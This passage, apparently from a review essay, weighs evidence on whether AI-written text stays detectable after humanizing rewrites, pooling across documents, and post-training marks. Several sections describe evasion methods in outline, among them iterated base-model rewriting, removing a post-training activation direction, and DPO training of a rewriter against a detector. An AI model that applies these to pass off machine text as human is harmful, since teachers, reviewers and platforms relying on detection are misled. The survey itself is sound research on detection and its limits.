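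AUROC at least accounts for how a detector scores human text, which guards against one false sign of survival. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports that a supervised detector usually still gave machine text high scores after a Mistral model had rewritten it to sound more human. But at its default threshold the detector also flagged 76.3% of formal human texts, so those high scores are weak evidence that the fingerprint survived.

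### Style or subject?

Unlike the zero-shot detectors, the style detector had 100 samples from the model it was looking for. Such samples might help any method that uses them for comparison, for instance because a model returns to the same subjects or gives the same sort of advice. To test this explanation, the semantic detector used the same 100 samples and also measured cosine similarity, but its vectors came from a network that groups texts by meaning. It averaged 0.73 across the attacks, compared with 0.95 for the style detector, so having samples can't by itself explain the result.

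This control is essential because style vectors contain a good deal of content. *Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion* reports a test in which a network is given one sentence and must pick the one that matches its style from two others, one with the same style but different content and one with the same content in a different style. LUAR, the kind of style network behind the detector, scored 5 out of 100, which means it nearly always picked the sentence with the same content. Without the semantic detector for comparison, a sceptic could reasonably say that the style detector was recognising the content of the models' text.

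The 2024 paper has further evidence against this objection. It compares several networks on unaltered text, including reviews that ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2 wrote when asked to copy a real reviewer's style. The researchers judged ten short documents together and measured performance only at false-positive rates below 1%, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The style network trained on Reddit scored 0.96, a second style network trained on pairs chosen to separate style from topic scored 0.93, and a network for meaning scored 0.72. If the first network had relied mostly on topic, the second should have scored much lower than it did.

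OUTFOX raised the semantic detector's score from 0.73 to 0.91, which suggests that the comments it produced also became more alike in content. The style detector's 0.99 on that attack is therefore weaker evidence about style than its scores on the other attacks.

### Traces of the disguise itself

A rewrite that moves a text away from its source's style may still be recognizable as a rewrite. Researchers first studied this with people who disguised their own writing. Michael Brennan and Rachel Greenstadt found that amateurs could disguise their writing well enough to reduce the accuracy of authorship attribution to chance. Afroz, Brennan and Greenstadt (2012), in *Detecting Hoaxes, Frauds, and Deception in Writing Style Online*, then asked whether software could detect that a text was disguised, even if it couldn't name the author.

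They collected ordinary business or academic writing from 68 people, who also wrote two new pieces of about 500 words. In one, the participants described their neighbourhood while hiding their style. In the other, they described their day in imitation of Cormac McCarthy's novel *The Road*. A classifier then sorted the texts into ordinary, disguised and imitative, using 707 features that ranged from punctuation to function words. The researchers measured success with the F-measure, or F1,

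F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of texts placed in a category that belong there, and R is the share of the category's texts that the classifier found. The score was 89.5% for disguised texts, 85% for imitations and 96.6% overall. The overall figure is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the texts were ordinary. A much cruder set of nine features reached 89% overall while scoring only 43% on disguised texts.

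People disguising their writing tended to use shorter words and sentences, and more function words such as "I", "my" and "there". The assignment may explain part of this, since anyone describing a neighbourhood needs "my" and "there are". Afroz and colleagues found that features unrelated to content worked as well as topic words, but function words can also reflect an assignment.

The classifier generalised poorly. It recognised only 57.1% of the winning entries, mostly by professional writers, in contests for parodies of Hemingway and Faulkner. It also failed on "A Gay Girl in Damascus", a hoax blog that Thomas MacMaster, an American man, wrote in the persona of a Syrian-American lesbian. It flagged just 14% of the posts, fewer than its own error rate would produce. Ordinary authorship attribution did better. When the candidates were MacMaster, his wife and the persona's earlier posts elsewhere,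 it assigned 54% of the blog posts to MacMaster. Much of the blog still resembled his writing, even though the classifier rarely detected a disguise.

In *A Girl Has A Name*, Mahmood, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2020) tested whether automatic obfuscation can be detected. They ran academic prose and blog posts through three tools. One simplifies a text by fixed rules, one pushes its statistics towards the average of a collection, and the third, Mutant-X, searches for the word substitutions that most confuse an attribution system. Because such substitutions often fit their context poorly, the researchers used language models to estimate how likely each word was, then trained classifiers on the pattern of those probabilities. The best classifiers reached F1 scores from 0.77 to 0.95 on four sets of texts, with an average of 0.87.

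Obfuscated texts that had fooled an attribution system were easier to detect than obfuscated texts as a whole, with scores of 0.95 against 0.92 for academic prose and 0.83 against 0.77 for blogs. This fits the idea that the changes needed to hide an author also make the obfuscation detectable. But these figures are optimistic because they come from the best of 160 detector designs on each set. Results also varied widely by obfuscation tool, with an average detection error of 7% for the rule-based simplifier and 72% for Mutant-X.

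There may be no general sign of disguise. The features that Afroz and colleagues had used to detect human disguises scored only 0.49 to 0.71 on automatic ones. Gröndahl and Asokan (2019), in *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings*, had already surveyed the literature and concluded that deception leaves no stylistic trace that holds across subjects. They added that studies had recognised obfuscation only for a few methods, and that each method probably needs its own detector. Mahmood and colleagues trained and tested their detectors on the same three tools, so their results don't show whether disguise has a general sign.

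Current language models also rewrite far more smoothly than the tools of 2020, which removes the sign that Mahmood and colleagues relied on. Some trace apparently remains. In *Humanized but Still True?*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) compared US federal agency texts with humanized rewrites of the same content. A general-purpose model, asked a single question about each text, separated the two with an AUROC of 0.864, about 0.2 higher than Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT or RADAR. At the threshold they used, it also labelled 24% of the human originals as AI, which is far too many for it to be used against individual writers. Signs of rewriting also don't show who wrote the first version, since a whistleblower hiding a personal style might produce them too.

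### Known samples, short comments and small models

An obvious weakness of the main experiment is that it relies on 100 samples from the right model, when a teacher or moderator usually doesn't know which model to suspect. Rivera Soto and colleagues tested this in an appendix with Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 14B and Mistral Nemo. They built the reference from one model's Reddit comments and used it to look for another's. The scores again cover only false-positive rates up to 1%. A score of s corresponds to catching a fraction of about 2s − 1 of the machine texts, averaged over that range.

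| Text to detect | With Qwen3 8B samples | With Qwen3 14B samples | With Mistral Nemo samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

With samples from the right model, the average is 0.87, or about 73% of machine texts caught. With samples from another model, it is 0.83, or about 66%. The researchers conclude that current instruction-tuned models largely share one fingerprint, which makes the objection much less serious. But two of the three models come from the same developer, and the comments appear to have been unaltered, so the test doesn't show what happens when the defender has the wrong samples and the text has also been attacked. The paper's later experiments come closer to that case, using a reference that mixed several models' output. Against each earlier attack, at least one detector, usually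 a stylistic one, still had strong results on Reddit comments, Amazon reviews and blog posts.

The machine-written comments in the paper's Reddit data averaged only 58 tokens, perhaps 45 words. Detectors that measure predictability do poorly on such short texts, and Fast-DetectGPT scored only 0.65 to 0.71 before any attack, so part of the style detector's lead comes from its rivals' difficulty with short texts. The style detector also has an advantage on Reddit because its network was trained on Reddit comments. The network did well on other kinds of writing in the 2024 paper, but mostly when it was given several documents together. Student essays are much longer than these comments, and Rivera Soto and colleagues didn't test the existing attacks on essays.

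The choice of models is the hardest part to defend, because most of those in the main experiment have 7 or 8 billion parameters and the strongest rewriter was GPT-4o-mini, from 2024. The Qwen3 appendix tests the researchers' own attack on newer generators but doesn't repeat the older attacks.

*Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested attribution on larger current models. Gemini, Claude, Grok and GPT summarised the same documents, so that subject matter couldn't reveal the source. Classifiers identified the right model 85.9% of the time, against 25% by chance. The researchers then tried to make one model's summaries pass for another's. The best of six published rewriting methods succeeded 33.1% of the time, and a rewriter they trained for the task succeeded 60.8% of the time. Current models therefore still have strong fingerprints.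 All of the published methods except DIPPER also aimed at a chosen model, so the trained rewriter's advantage probably comes from its training and not from having a target. A failed forgery can still hide the source, as when a GPT summary rewritten to resemble Gemini's was classified as Grok's.

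## The case that the fingerprint can be removed

Most of the evidence that the fingerprint survives comes from style-embedding detectors that already have samples of a model's writing. The commercial detectors that schools buy are instead trained mainly on the output of post-trained assistants. If such a detector mainly recognises the habits that post-training adds, machine-written text without those habits should pass as human. Xu and colleagues tested this prediction on GPTZero and Pangram, then built a rewriter that exploits it.

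### Continuations from base models

Xu and colleagues took the first sentence of each of 256 human-written passages, including news reports, research abstracts and encyclopaedia articles. They had both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B continue each sentence. Meta had also put the instruction-tuned version through preference optimization. The detectors were given only the continuation and returned a probability that a human had written it. The table gives the averages.

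| Detector | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 96.7% | 30.3% |
| Pangram | 98.8% | 17.1% |

In the examples that Xu and colleagues print, nearly every individual score is close to 0% or 100%, so these averages roughly match the share of texts that would pass. The gap was similar for Qwen3 8B. It was also similar when the opening sentences came from machine-written passages, although human openings made the continuations look slightly more human.

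Both versions of each model received the same input here, so a difference in input can't explain the gap. Anand and colleagues found a similar gap after giving base models a bare opening and post-trained models a written request, so the request might have caused part of the difference. When they gave both versions the bare opening in three pairs of models, the detection rate was still 31, 51 and 90 percentage points higher for the post-trained versions.

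### Rewriting machine text with a base model

A base model can't write an essay to order, so this result alone is of little use for disguising one. Xu and colleagues therefore looked for a way to give finished machine text the style of a base model. They had a commercial model paraphrase nearly 12,000 human passages, then trained a base model to turn each paraphrase back into the human original. They trained it only lightly, to keep it close to its original behaviour, and used no detector scores in training.

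The rewriter then works in rounds, each time rewriting its previous output. One pass leaves much of the source's phrasing in place. Later passes start from text that already looks more human, which helps for the same reason that a human opening helped in the continuation test.

Xu and colleagues put 256 machine-written passages through ten rounds of rewriting, using models with between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters. Over the rounds, the passages scored as more human on both detectors but drifted from their original meaning. Models with more than about 4 billion parameters did little better than models of that size.

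One passage, about police officers who built a "crime scene" sandcastle during a training exercise, scored 0% human on both Pangram and GPTZero. After two rounds of rewriting it scored 100% on Pangram and 21% on GPTZero, and after ten it scored 100% on both. A language model rated the tenth version 9 out of 10 for keeping the original meaning. But that version also says that someone filmed the officers, quotes the force as "appalled", and moves an earlier police scandal from 2016 to November 2018, none of which is in the original. The ratings therefore understate how far the meaning drifted, and the reported trade-off between meaning and evasion depends on them. The model did mark another rewrite down to 6, a plot summary in which a young woman returning to Jerusalem became "a little girl".

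The results also varied between detectors. A mathematics abstract reached 99.9% human on GPTZero after ten rounds of rewriting but stayed at 0% on Pangram. Xu and colleagues print five passages in their appendix, chosen without regard to the outcome. Before any rewriting, GPTZero scored two of them as almost certainly human, and Pangram scored one that way.

Other methods did much worse against the same two detectors. Asking a model to paraphrase the text achieved almost nothing, as would be expected if that model is an assistant with its own post-trained habits. Swapping letters for lookalike characters raised Pangram's human score slightly and hardly affected GPTZero. Only DIPPER, the paraphrasing model that had weakened the style detector in earlier tests, achieved a meaningful trade-off. The new rewriter clearly beat it.

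StealthRL, a paraphraser that its developers had trained by reinforcement learning to fool open-source detectors, also failed, which shows that what it learned from those detectors didn't carry over to commercial ones. Xu and colleagues didn't try reinforcement learning against GPTZero or Pangram themselves, so the result is little evidence of whether that would work.

### How deep the marks go

A rewriter can also start from an instruction-tuned model. Xu and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Qwen the same light training, and the models' rewrites followed the same pattern. This fits better with the idea that an assistant's habits are easy to remove than with the idea that the method works only because a base model has never learned them. As a further control, they trained the instruction-tuned models on ordinary educational web pages, with no rewriting task, and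 then repeated the continuation test. The models regained much of the human score they had lost in post-training.

However, the marks can't be just a short list of telltale words. When Xu and colleagues retrained only the model's output layer, the last step, which converts its internal state into probabilities for the next token, the method largely failed. Llama's rewrites got human scores only by losing far more of their meaning, and Qwen's scores stayed low. Since changing how readily a model picks certain words was not enough, the habits must partly depend on earlier stages of its computation.

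While a model writes, its internal state at each layer is a long vector of numbers, and Anand and colleagues looked for the fingerprints in these vectors. They averaged the vectors for a post-trained model and for its base version, and took the difference as the direction in which post-training had moved the model. They then removed that component from the post-trained model's vectors as it wrote. In seven of eleven models, this cut the share of texts that Pangram flagged by 73 to 98 percentage points. Removing random directions instead, which they tested in four of the models, changed the share by less than two points.

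The effect was smaller on other detectors. After the direction was removed, Pangram flagged only 1.6% of Gemma 2 9B's texts, but Binoculars still flagged 72%. Anand and colleagues had used Pangram's results to decide which layer's direction to remove, so it isn't surprising that Pangram was affected most. A language model used as a judge rated the altered texts below the intact assistant's for fluency and relevance, but above the base model's. On Tülu 3 8B and OLMo 3 7B, two models from the Allen Institute for AI, the procedure lowered the flag rate by only about six points. The marks in those models may not lie along a single direction.

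Xu and colleagues' method failed on one model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano, which they could train only through OpenAI's service. Its rewrites kept their meaning over ten rounds, but their human scores stayed low. The researchers suspect that the service adds some post-training of its own, but they couldn't check this. If they are right, a developer can keep its closed model from being trained into this kind of rewriter. People could still run the closed model's text through an open rewriter.

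### The precedent from human authors

People can also hide their own style, at least from the software that researchers have tested. Brennan and Greenstadt collected volunteers' ordinary writing, along with passages in which the volunteers tried to disguise their style or imitate someone else's. Peersman, Edwards and colleagues (2022), in a survey of research on identifying cybercriminals by their writing, report that in an extended study of this collection with forty candidate authors, the software's precision (the share of its attributions that were correct) fell from over 80% on ordinary writing to under 10% on disguised passages and under 5% on imitations. Random guessing would be right 2.5% of the time.

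Kacmarcik and Gamon were less successful when they used a computer to help disguise the *Federalist Papers*. They changed about 14 words in every thousand, choosing the most revealing ones, but a technique called unmasking still detected the disguise. Unmasking trains a classifier to tell two texts apart, removes the features the classifier relied on most, and repeats the process. The classifier's accuracy falls slowly if the texts are by different authors, because they differ in many ways, but it collapses if one is a disguised text and the other is the same author's ordinary writing, because they differ in only a few.

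The volunteers wrote whole new passages, which may be why they did better than an edit to a few words. Xu and colleagues' rewriter also reworks every sentence, and some of its results have the short, simple sentences typical of people disguising their writing. After ten rounds, a machine-written article about the end of Google's printing service begins "Google Cloud Print will be shut down" and continues in similarly plain statements.

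The volunteers only had to stop writing as they had before, whereas a disguised machine text also has to avoid resembling machine writing in general. But if a detector identifies machine writing only by an assistant's habits, losing those habits is enough to evade it. Afroz and colleagues found that the attempt to hide a style can also be detected. Peersman and colleagues cite a further test, on Brennan and Greenstadt's collection, in which software correctly identified 5 of 6 deceptive documents but also misclassified 6 of 28 honest ones as deceptive.

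### Continuing a passage and answering a request

The continuation test supports the prediction for text that continues an existing opening. People who use detectors usually care about text that someone requested, such as an essay on a set question. *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection* (Dhingra and Pruthi, 2026) provides evidence on both kinds of text, using the newer Pangram 4.

They first repeated the continuation test with six base models and 30 openings that an AI agent had written. Pangram 4 classed 139 of the 180 continuations as human. The results differed widely between models:

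| Base model | Continuations flagged as wholly or partly AI, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 14 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 1 |

With so few texts per model, these rates are rough, and the true rate for OLMo 2 32B could be as high as 17%. Still, larger models clearly passed more often, presumably because they imitate human writing better, and in theory a perfect imitation would be undetectable. The smaller models' results show that Pangram also picks up features that don't come from post-training. Dhingra and Pruthi suspect that Qwen3 did worst because its developers included a large amount of synthetic assistant-style data in its original training. If so, the distinction between base and post-trained models is becoming less clear.

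They then had OLMo 2 32B answer requests directly, with two example answers to show it the format. Pangram gives each text an AI score between 0 and 1. The same model's continuations had averaged 0.03. Its short stories averaged 0.11, its answers to prompts with precise instructions 0.60, and its answers to health questions 0.85. Claude wrote the examples for the instruction prompts, which might explain their high score, but physicians wrote the examples for the health questions. Answers to questions may look like assistant text whatever model writes them, or the base model may have learned the format from chatbot answers in its training data. Either way, the kind of task can make a text look machine-written even when a base model wrote it. The base model's answers were also poor. Only 7% of its stories were coherent, and it followed all of the instructions in 45% of the prompts that tested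 this.

A rewriter avoids the second problem because it changes only the style of an answer that an assistant has already written. Dhingra and Pruthi ran the rewriter released by Xu and colleagues on answers by Claude Opus 5. Each table cell gives a quality score followed by Pangram 4's average AI score. The quality score measures coherence for stories, compliance for precise instructions, performance against a medical marking scheme for health questions, and fidelity to the source for questions about a document.

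| Task | Claude's answer | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short stories | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.95 / 0.88 | 0.89 / 0.73 |
| Precise instructions | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.19 / 0.66 | 0.18 / 0.52 |
| Health questions | 0.70 / 1.00 | 0.54 / 0.49 | 0.41 / 0.43 |
| Questions about a document | 0.82 / 0.13 | 0.03 / 0.04 | 0.01 / 0.07 |

The rewriter lowered Pangram's score on all four tasks, but on the first three much of the text still read as machine-written after ten rounds. Rewriting severely damaged quality wherever exact content mattered, because the rewriter receives only the answer, not the request. If the request forbids a certain word, the rewriter can't take that into account. Invented details like those in the sandcastle story would also ruin an answer that has to stay faithful to a document.

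Dhingra and Pruthi were comparing the rewriter with their own evasion method, so they had some interest in showing its weaknesses. Even so, their results differ enough from those of Xu and colleagues to need an explanation. The source texts may explain the difference, because Xu and colleagues used passages from collections published in 2024, some of which already passed as human, while Dhingra and Pruthi used text from Claude Opus 5, a much newer model with a strong style. Changes to the detector may also explain it. Pangram (2026) reports that version 3.3, released in the same month as Xu and colleagues' paper, catches more humanized text than its predecessor, and version 4 came later. Nobody ran the old passages through the new detector, so the two studies don't show how much each change mattered.

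According to Dhingra and Pruthi, Pangram's developers don't intend their detector to catch base-model text. That is a reasonable commercial choice, since few people write with base models, but it means the continuation results show a limit of these products and not necessarily of detection in general. Xu and colleagues didn't test a style-embedding detector, the kind that the case for survival depends on. Suzuki and colleagues showed that base models also have their own fingerprints, so someone with samples from the right rewriter might still be able to trace a text that has lost its assistant habits.

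### Must post-training leave a mark?

Xu and colleagues end with two open questions. The first is whether current kinds of detectors can reliably identify text from a true base model. The second is whether post-training necessarily leaves a detectable fingerprint or whether better methods could avoid it.

Models that have gone through instruction tuning but not preference optimization can show whether the second stage is essential to the mark. The Allen Institute for AI publishes such intermediate versions of Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, and Anand and colleagues tried their removal procedure on each stage. They report how far Pangram's flag rate fell and not the rate itself, but a rate can't fall by more points than it started with. The drops for the instruction-tuned Tülu 3 therefore give a minimum for how often Pangram had flagged its intact output:

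- scientific abstracts, at least 59%
- short stories, at least 56%
- college essays, at least 51%
- opinion pieces, at least 36%
- news articles, at least 12%

The base model in this comparison is Llama 3.1 8B. Across all the base models in the study, Pangram flagged only 9.2% of texts, so instruction tuning alone seems to leave a clear mark. After preference optimization, the procedure had almost no effect on Tülu 3 outside news, although Pangram flagged 99% of the final model's texts. The later stages may have spread the mark more widely through the model. This can't be a general effect of preference optimization, because the procedure still worked well on Meta's post-trained version of the same Llama base model. The procedure mostly raised the flag rate on the instruction-tuned OLMo 3, so that model gives no comparable minimum.

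The mathematics of preference optimization suggests that the mark is avoidable in principle. Take two wordings, a and b, of the same answer. Under the optimum given earlier, training changes the odds between them to

π(a)/π(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

If the reward model scores both wordings equally, the last factor is 1 and the language model keeps its earlier preference. Training could then improve the content of answers without changing their style. But this would require raters and reward models with no stylistic preferences, since even the slight preference that Juzek and Ward measured could create a habit.

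Instruction tuning is harder to make neutral because the model learns to imitate its example answers, including their style. If people wrote those answers, the model should pick up a style closer to theirs, which might still be distinctive without looking machine-written.

The closest existing test is Xu and Zubiaga's experiment on technical questions, where people wrote the example answers and voted on them. After RLHF, GPTZero detected the model's answers about as easily as the base model's, and Fast-DetectGPT detected them less easily. This fits the view that post-training on human text and votes needn't leave a lasting mark. But the code in the answers makes GPTZero's scores less reliable, and the model was a 7-billion-parameter Llama from 2023. A stronger test would post-train two copies of one base model, changing only who wrote the example answers, then run the outputs of both through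 current detectors.

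## The case that it survives only across many documents

GPTZero and Pangram each judged one passage at a time when the base-model rewriter got passages past them. A third view accepts that evasion can work on a single text, where any detector is limited in what it can do. It holds that evasion still fails across a body of work, because a difference too small to notice in one document adds up over many.

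### The limit on a single text

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved an upper limit on any detector's AUROC, whatever features it uses. The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text. For any set of texts, such as all essays containing the word "delve", human and machine writing each have some probability of falling into the set. TV is the largest difference between these two probabilities for any set. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if no text could come from both.

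A detector with a fixed threshold also picks out a set, namely the texts it flags. Its true-positive rate (TPR) can therefore exceed its false-positive rate (FPR) by at most TV:

TPR ≤ FPR + TV.

AUROC is the average true-positive rate over all false-positive rates from 0 to 1. Averaging this ceiling, which stops rising when it reaches 1, gives the bound

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.1, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.595, and if TV is 0.5, the limit is 0.875. The limit on the detection rate at a given false-positive rate matters more to someone who must keep false accusations rare. With a TV of 0.1 and a false-positive rate of 1%, no detector can catch more than 11% of machine texts, and catching 90% would require a TV of at least 0.89.

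The mathematics is sound, so the dispute is about how large TV is in practice. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that it shrinks as models improve, but their evidence is thin. In one test, small neural networks learned artificial three-token sequences. The other compared text from four sizes of GPT-2 with web text, but it sorted the vocabulary into five groups and recorded only each token's group, which discards most of a stylistic fingerprint. GPT-2 is also a base model, so the test leaves out the habits that post-training adds, and those may make a more capable assistant easier to detect.

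Recent results suggest that TV is large for undisguised text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, given only a prompt and one document, caught 97% of fully machine-written texts while wrongly flagging 0.01% of English human texts. Pangram 4.1 did equally well. By the first inequality, the TV between those human and machine texts is at least 0.97. Pooling therefore matters mainly for text disguised well enough to make TV small.

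### How more texts help

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied a month after Sadasivan and colleagues that the bound is too pessimistic when a detector can see several texts from one source. The relevant distance is then the one between whole collections of n human texts and n machine texts. It grows with n and approaches 1 exponentially fast,

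TVₙ ≈ 1 − e^(−nI),

where I, the Chernoff information, measures how much the two sources differ and is above zero unless they are identical. If TV for a single text is δ, reaching an AUROC of ε takes a number of texts on the order of

(1/δ²) × log(1/(1 − ε)).

Any fixed gap therefore becomes detectable with enough texts, but a small gap can require a great many. Halving δ quadruples the number needed, and raising the target AUROC from 0.9 to 0.99 doubles it.

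This illustration uses invented figures and the same assumptions as the earlier pooling example (independent bell-curve scores, and sources that are wholly human or wholly machine), except that a very good disguise has narrowed the average gap from 0.5 standard deviations to 0.2. A detector that averages the scores of n texts then has an AUROC of Φ(0.2 × √(n/2)), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

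| Texts from each source | AUROC | Machine sources caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 2% |
| 25 | 0.76 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 400 | 0.998 | 95% |

Even 100 texts, with an AUROC that looks good, would leave most of the machine sources undetected at that false-positive rate.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested pooling on news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs. A simple classifier based on word counts had an AUROC of 0.73 on single texts and 0.97 on pairs from the same source. Under the assumptions above, a second text would raise the AUROC only to about 0.81, so much of the improvement probably came from retraining the classifier on pairs. In another test, paraphrasing lowered a supervised detector's performance by about 15%, but the detector still did better on longer passages.

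### A rewriter that imitates particular people

The strongest experimental support for this view comes from the second half of the 2026 paper by Rivera Soto and colleagues. After finding that existing attacks leave a recognisable style, they built a rewriter that imitates a chosen person. They trained Mistral 7B on comments by about 63,000 Reddit users, pairing each comment with machine paraphrases, so that the model learned to restore the original wording using other examples of the same person's writing. They then trained a detector specifically to recognise the rewriter's text, and used DPO to move the rewriter towards outputs that the detector scored as human.

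The results look quite unlike an assistant's prose. For example, Mistral 7B's comment about *Game of Thrones* became "Lol yea it was killing me I was so pumped", with a perplexity of 139.

Rivera Soto and colleagues tested the rewriter on Reddit comments, Amazon reviews and blog posts against nine detectors, including zero-shot, supervised and style-embedding types. They averaged each detector's scores over a pool of documents and reported the best detector's result. On single texts, all nine performed close to chance. On Reddit, the rewriter resisted detection up to about 50 pooled comments, whereas Mistral 7B trained against Fast-DetectGPT was detectable with five. On blogs, the rewriter was also detectable with five posts. The researchers attribute its weaker evasion there to its training on Reddit, since blog posts are more formal and structured.

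They repeated the test on text from newer generators (Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 14B and Mistral Nemo). Averaged over false-positive rates up to 1%, the best detector caught about 18% of single rewritten blog posts, 74% of pools of five, 95% of pools of ten and every pool of 25. For pools of ten, it caught about 24% of the Amazon texts and 35% of the Reddit comments, even though the rewriter did well on Reddit.

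A detector can also pool evidence across the paragraphs of one long document. In a test on 250 essays, when the rewriter processed each essay whole, the best detector caught about 58% of the essays from one paragraph and all of them from three. When the rewriter handled each paragraph separately, the detector caught about 7% from one paragraph and 48% from five. The rewriter had been trained on short comments, which probably explains why it evaded detection better on short passages.

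The nine detectors did not include GPTZero, Pangram or a current frontier model. Rivera Soto and colleagues asked Qwen3 14B to act as a detector, and it did no better than guessing, even on undisguised comments. But detection by prompting has improved quickly. Desai and colleagues tested whether 72 models could tell who wrote a text and who had its ideas. The share of documents judged correctly on both counts rose from 27% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 91% for Claude Fable 5.2. Stronger detectors might need fewer than 50 comments to detect the rewriter, perhaps only one.

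### One person is not an average of people

The Reddit test data contain one comment from each of 12,000 users, so a pool of 50 human comments seems to come from 50 different people, and a pool of rewritten comments seems to imitate many people. Comparing the pools shows whether the rewriter's output differs as a whole from what Reddit users write. A teacher or moderator usually has many texts by one person, whose habits don't average out across them.

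Some people consistently write more like a machine than others, and collecting more of their texts doesn't remove that difference. In the illustration with a gap of 0.2 standard deviations, suppose a tenth of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between sources and the rest from differences between texts. The variance of a source's average score over n texts is then 0.1 + 0.9/n, which never falls below 0.1. The AUROC is 0.65 with 25 texts and 0.67 with 100, and further texts barely raise it.

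Chakraborty and colleagues allow for some dependence between texts in a second theorem. It adds to the required number of texts a term proportional to

(1/δ) × Σ (cⱼ − 1)ρⱼ,

where cⱼ is the number of texts in a group of related ones and ρⱼ is how strongly they depend on one another. If all the texts belong to one group, this term grows in step with the number of texts. When ρ is large compared with δ, collecting more texts then never satisfies the requirement.

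An estimator that judges whole collections has already made this kind of error. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) tested a method that uses the adjectives in a collection to estimate how much of its text is machine-written. For computer science papers from 2020 to 2022, before machine writing was common, the method put the machine-written share at 13.1% for review papers and 1.9% for other papers. Pangram flagged none of them. Review papers presumably use more of the adjectives that the method associates with machines. A larger collection would have reduced the random error in the 13.1% estimate but not its bias.

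The natural remedy is to compare a person's new writing with their earlier writing, which cancels out lasting habits. Oliveira, Mohoni and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration or Academic Misconduct?*, built writing profiles of this kind from student work and tested them against language models told to mimic the students. Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, had GPT-4o impersonate particular people in emails, text messages and social media posts. The impersonations didn't get past systems that check whether a given person wrote a text, partly because they used a more varied vocabulary than real people do. That study tested only prompting, and a model trained to rewrite text might do better. The comparison also requires earlier writing that is certainly the person's own, which is harder to find for students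 who have always had access to a chatbot.

### Who holds many texts from one source

Rivera Soto and colleagues argue that those who most need detection already have multiple texts by each writer. Schools keep students' earlier essays and discussion posts, conference organisers can pool all the reviews one reviewer submits, and platforms store users' full histories.

These pools vary greatly in size. Desai and colleagues used a corpus of 15,136 reviews by 3,342 reviewers from the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning, between four and five each. Oliveira and colleagues used 1,889 documents for 540 authorship questions, about three and a half per question, including the machine-written texts they added. Essays and reviews are much longer than Reddit comments, so each one provides more evidence, but neither collection comes close to 50 documents per person.

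Social media platforms have much larger pools of text, and software already uses them. *PILOT* (2025) describes a tool for customising social media feeds that runs Binoculars on each author's combined recent posts, because most single posts are too short for the detector. The tool then shows the result on every post by that author, so one mistake affects them all. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) describes a bot detector that scores each of a user's tweets and uses the average, the extremes and the share of tweets above a threshold.

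However, a platform also has information about an account that rewriting can't change. *Account-history features for social bot detection* (2026) reports a test on 2,432 Twitter accounts, 43% of them bots. A classifier that used only account details, such as age and number of followers, had an AUROC of 0.977, against 0.830 for one that used only the content. Using both gave 0.981. So where pooling is easiest, the text may add little to the account details. That result comes from one set of accounts, and account details would be less useful against an operator who takes over old accounts.

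Platforms also tend to recheck an account whenever it posts, and each check is another chance of a false alarm. *Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2024) limits this risk with an imaginary gambler who bets that each new text will look machine-written. If the source is human, the gambler's wealth isn't expected to grow, so the chance that it ever reaches 100 times the starting amount is at most 1%. The detector can therefore keep adding texts and declare the source a machine only when the wealth reaches that level. This protects only people whose texts score about the same, on average, as the human reference texts, so someone with unusual habits could still set off the alarm.

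### Sources that mix human and machine writing

Many people use a model for only some of their writing. If a share α of a person's texts comes from a machine, the distance between that person's output and purely human writing shrinks from TV to α × TV. The number of texts needed for detection grows with the inverse square of the distance, so detecting someone who uses a machine for a quarter of their texts takes 16 times as many. In the illustration, 400 texts from such a person would give an AUROC of only about 0.76, as 25 wholly machine-written texts did.

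Averaging can even weaken the evidence. If one of a student's ten essays is machine-written, averaging the ten scores shrinks the signal tenfold but the random variation only about threefold, so the average is weaker evidence than that essay's score alone. *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text* (2023) addresses the related problem of detecting a few altered sentences in a long text. It argues that methods generally fail on such rare, weak signals unless they exploit the rarity, for example by looking for a few unusual sentences instead of a change in the average.

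Another approach is to estimate α itself, as the adjective method does. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) gives the mathematics. If P(x) is the probability of a sentence x in human writing and Q(x) its probability in machine writing, the estimate is the α that maximises

Σ log((1 − α)P(xᵢ) + αQ(xᵢ))

over all the sentences in a collection. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026), which uses such an estimate for scientific papers, cites earlier tests with errors below 3.5%. The 13.1% for old review papers shows how much larger the error can be when P describes the wrong kind of human writing. A person's own habits could mislead the estimate in the same way.

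Writing that a model has only edited is even harder to recognise. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports a classifier that sorted texts into human, machine-edited and machine-written. It misclassified 32% of the machine-edited texts as human, compared with 5% of the machine-written ones. If editing leaves no consistent trace, pooling many edited texts would do little to help detect it.

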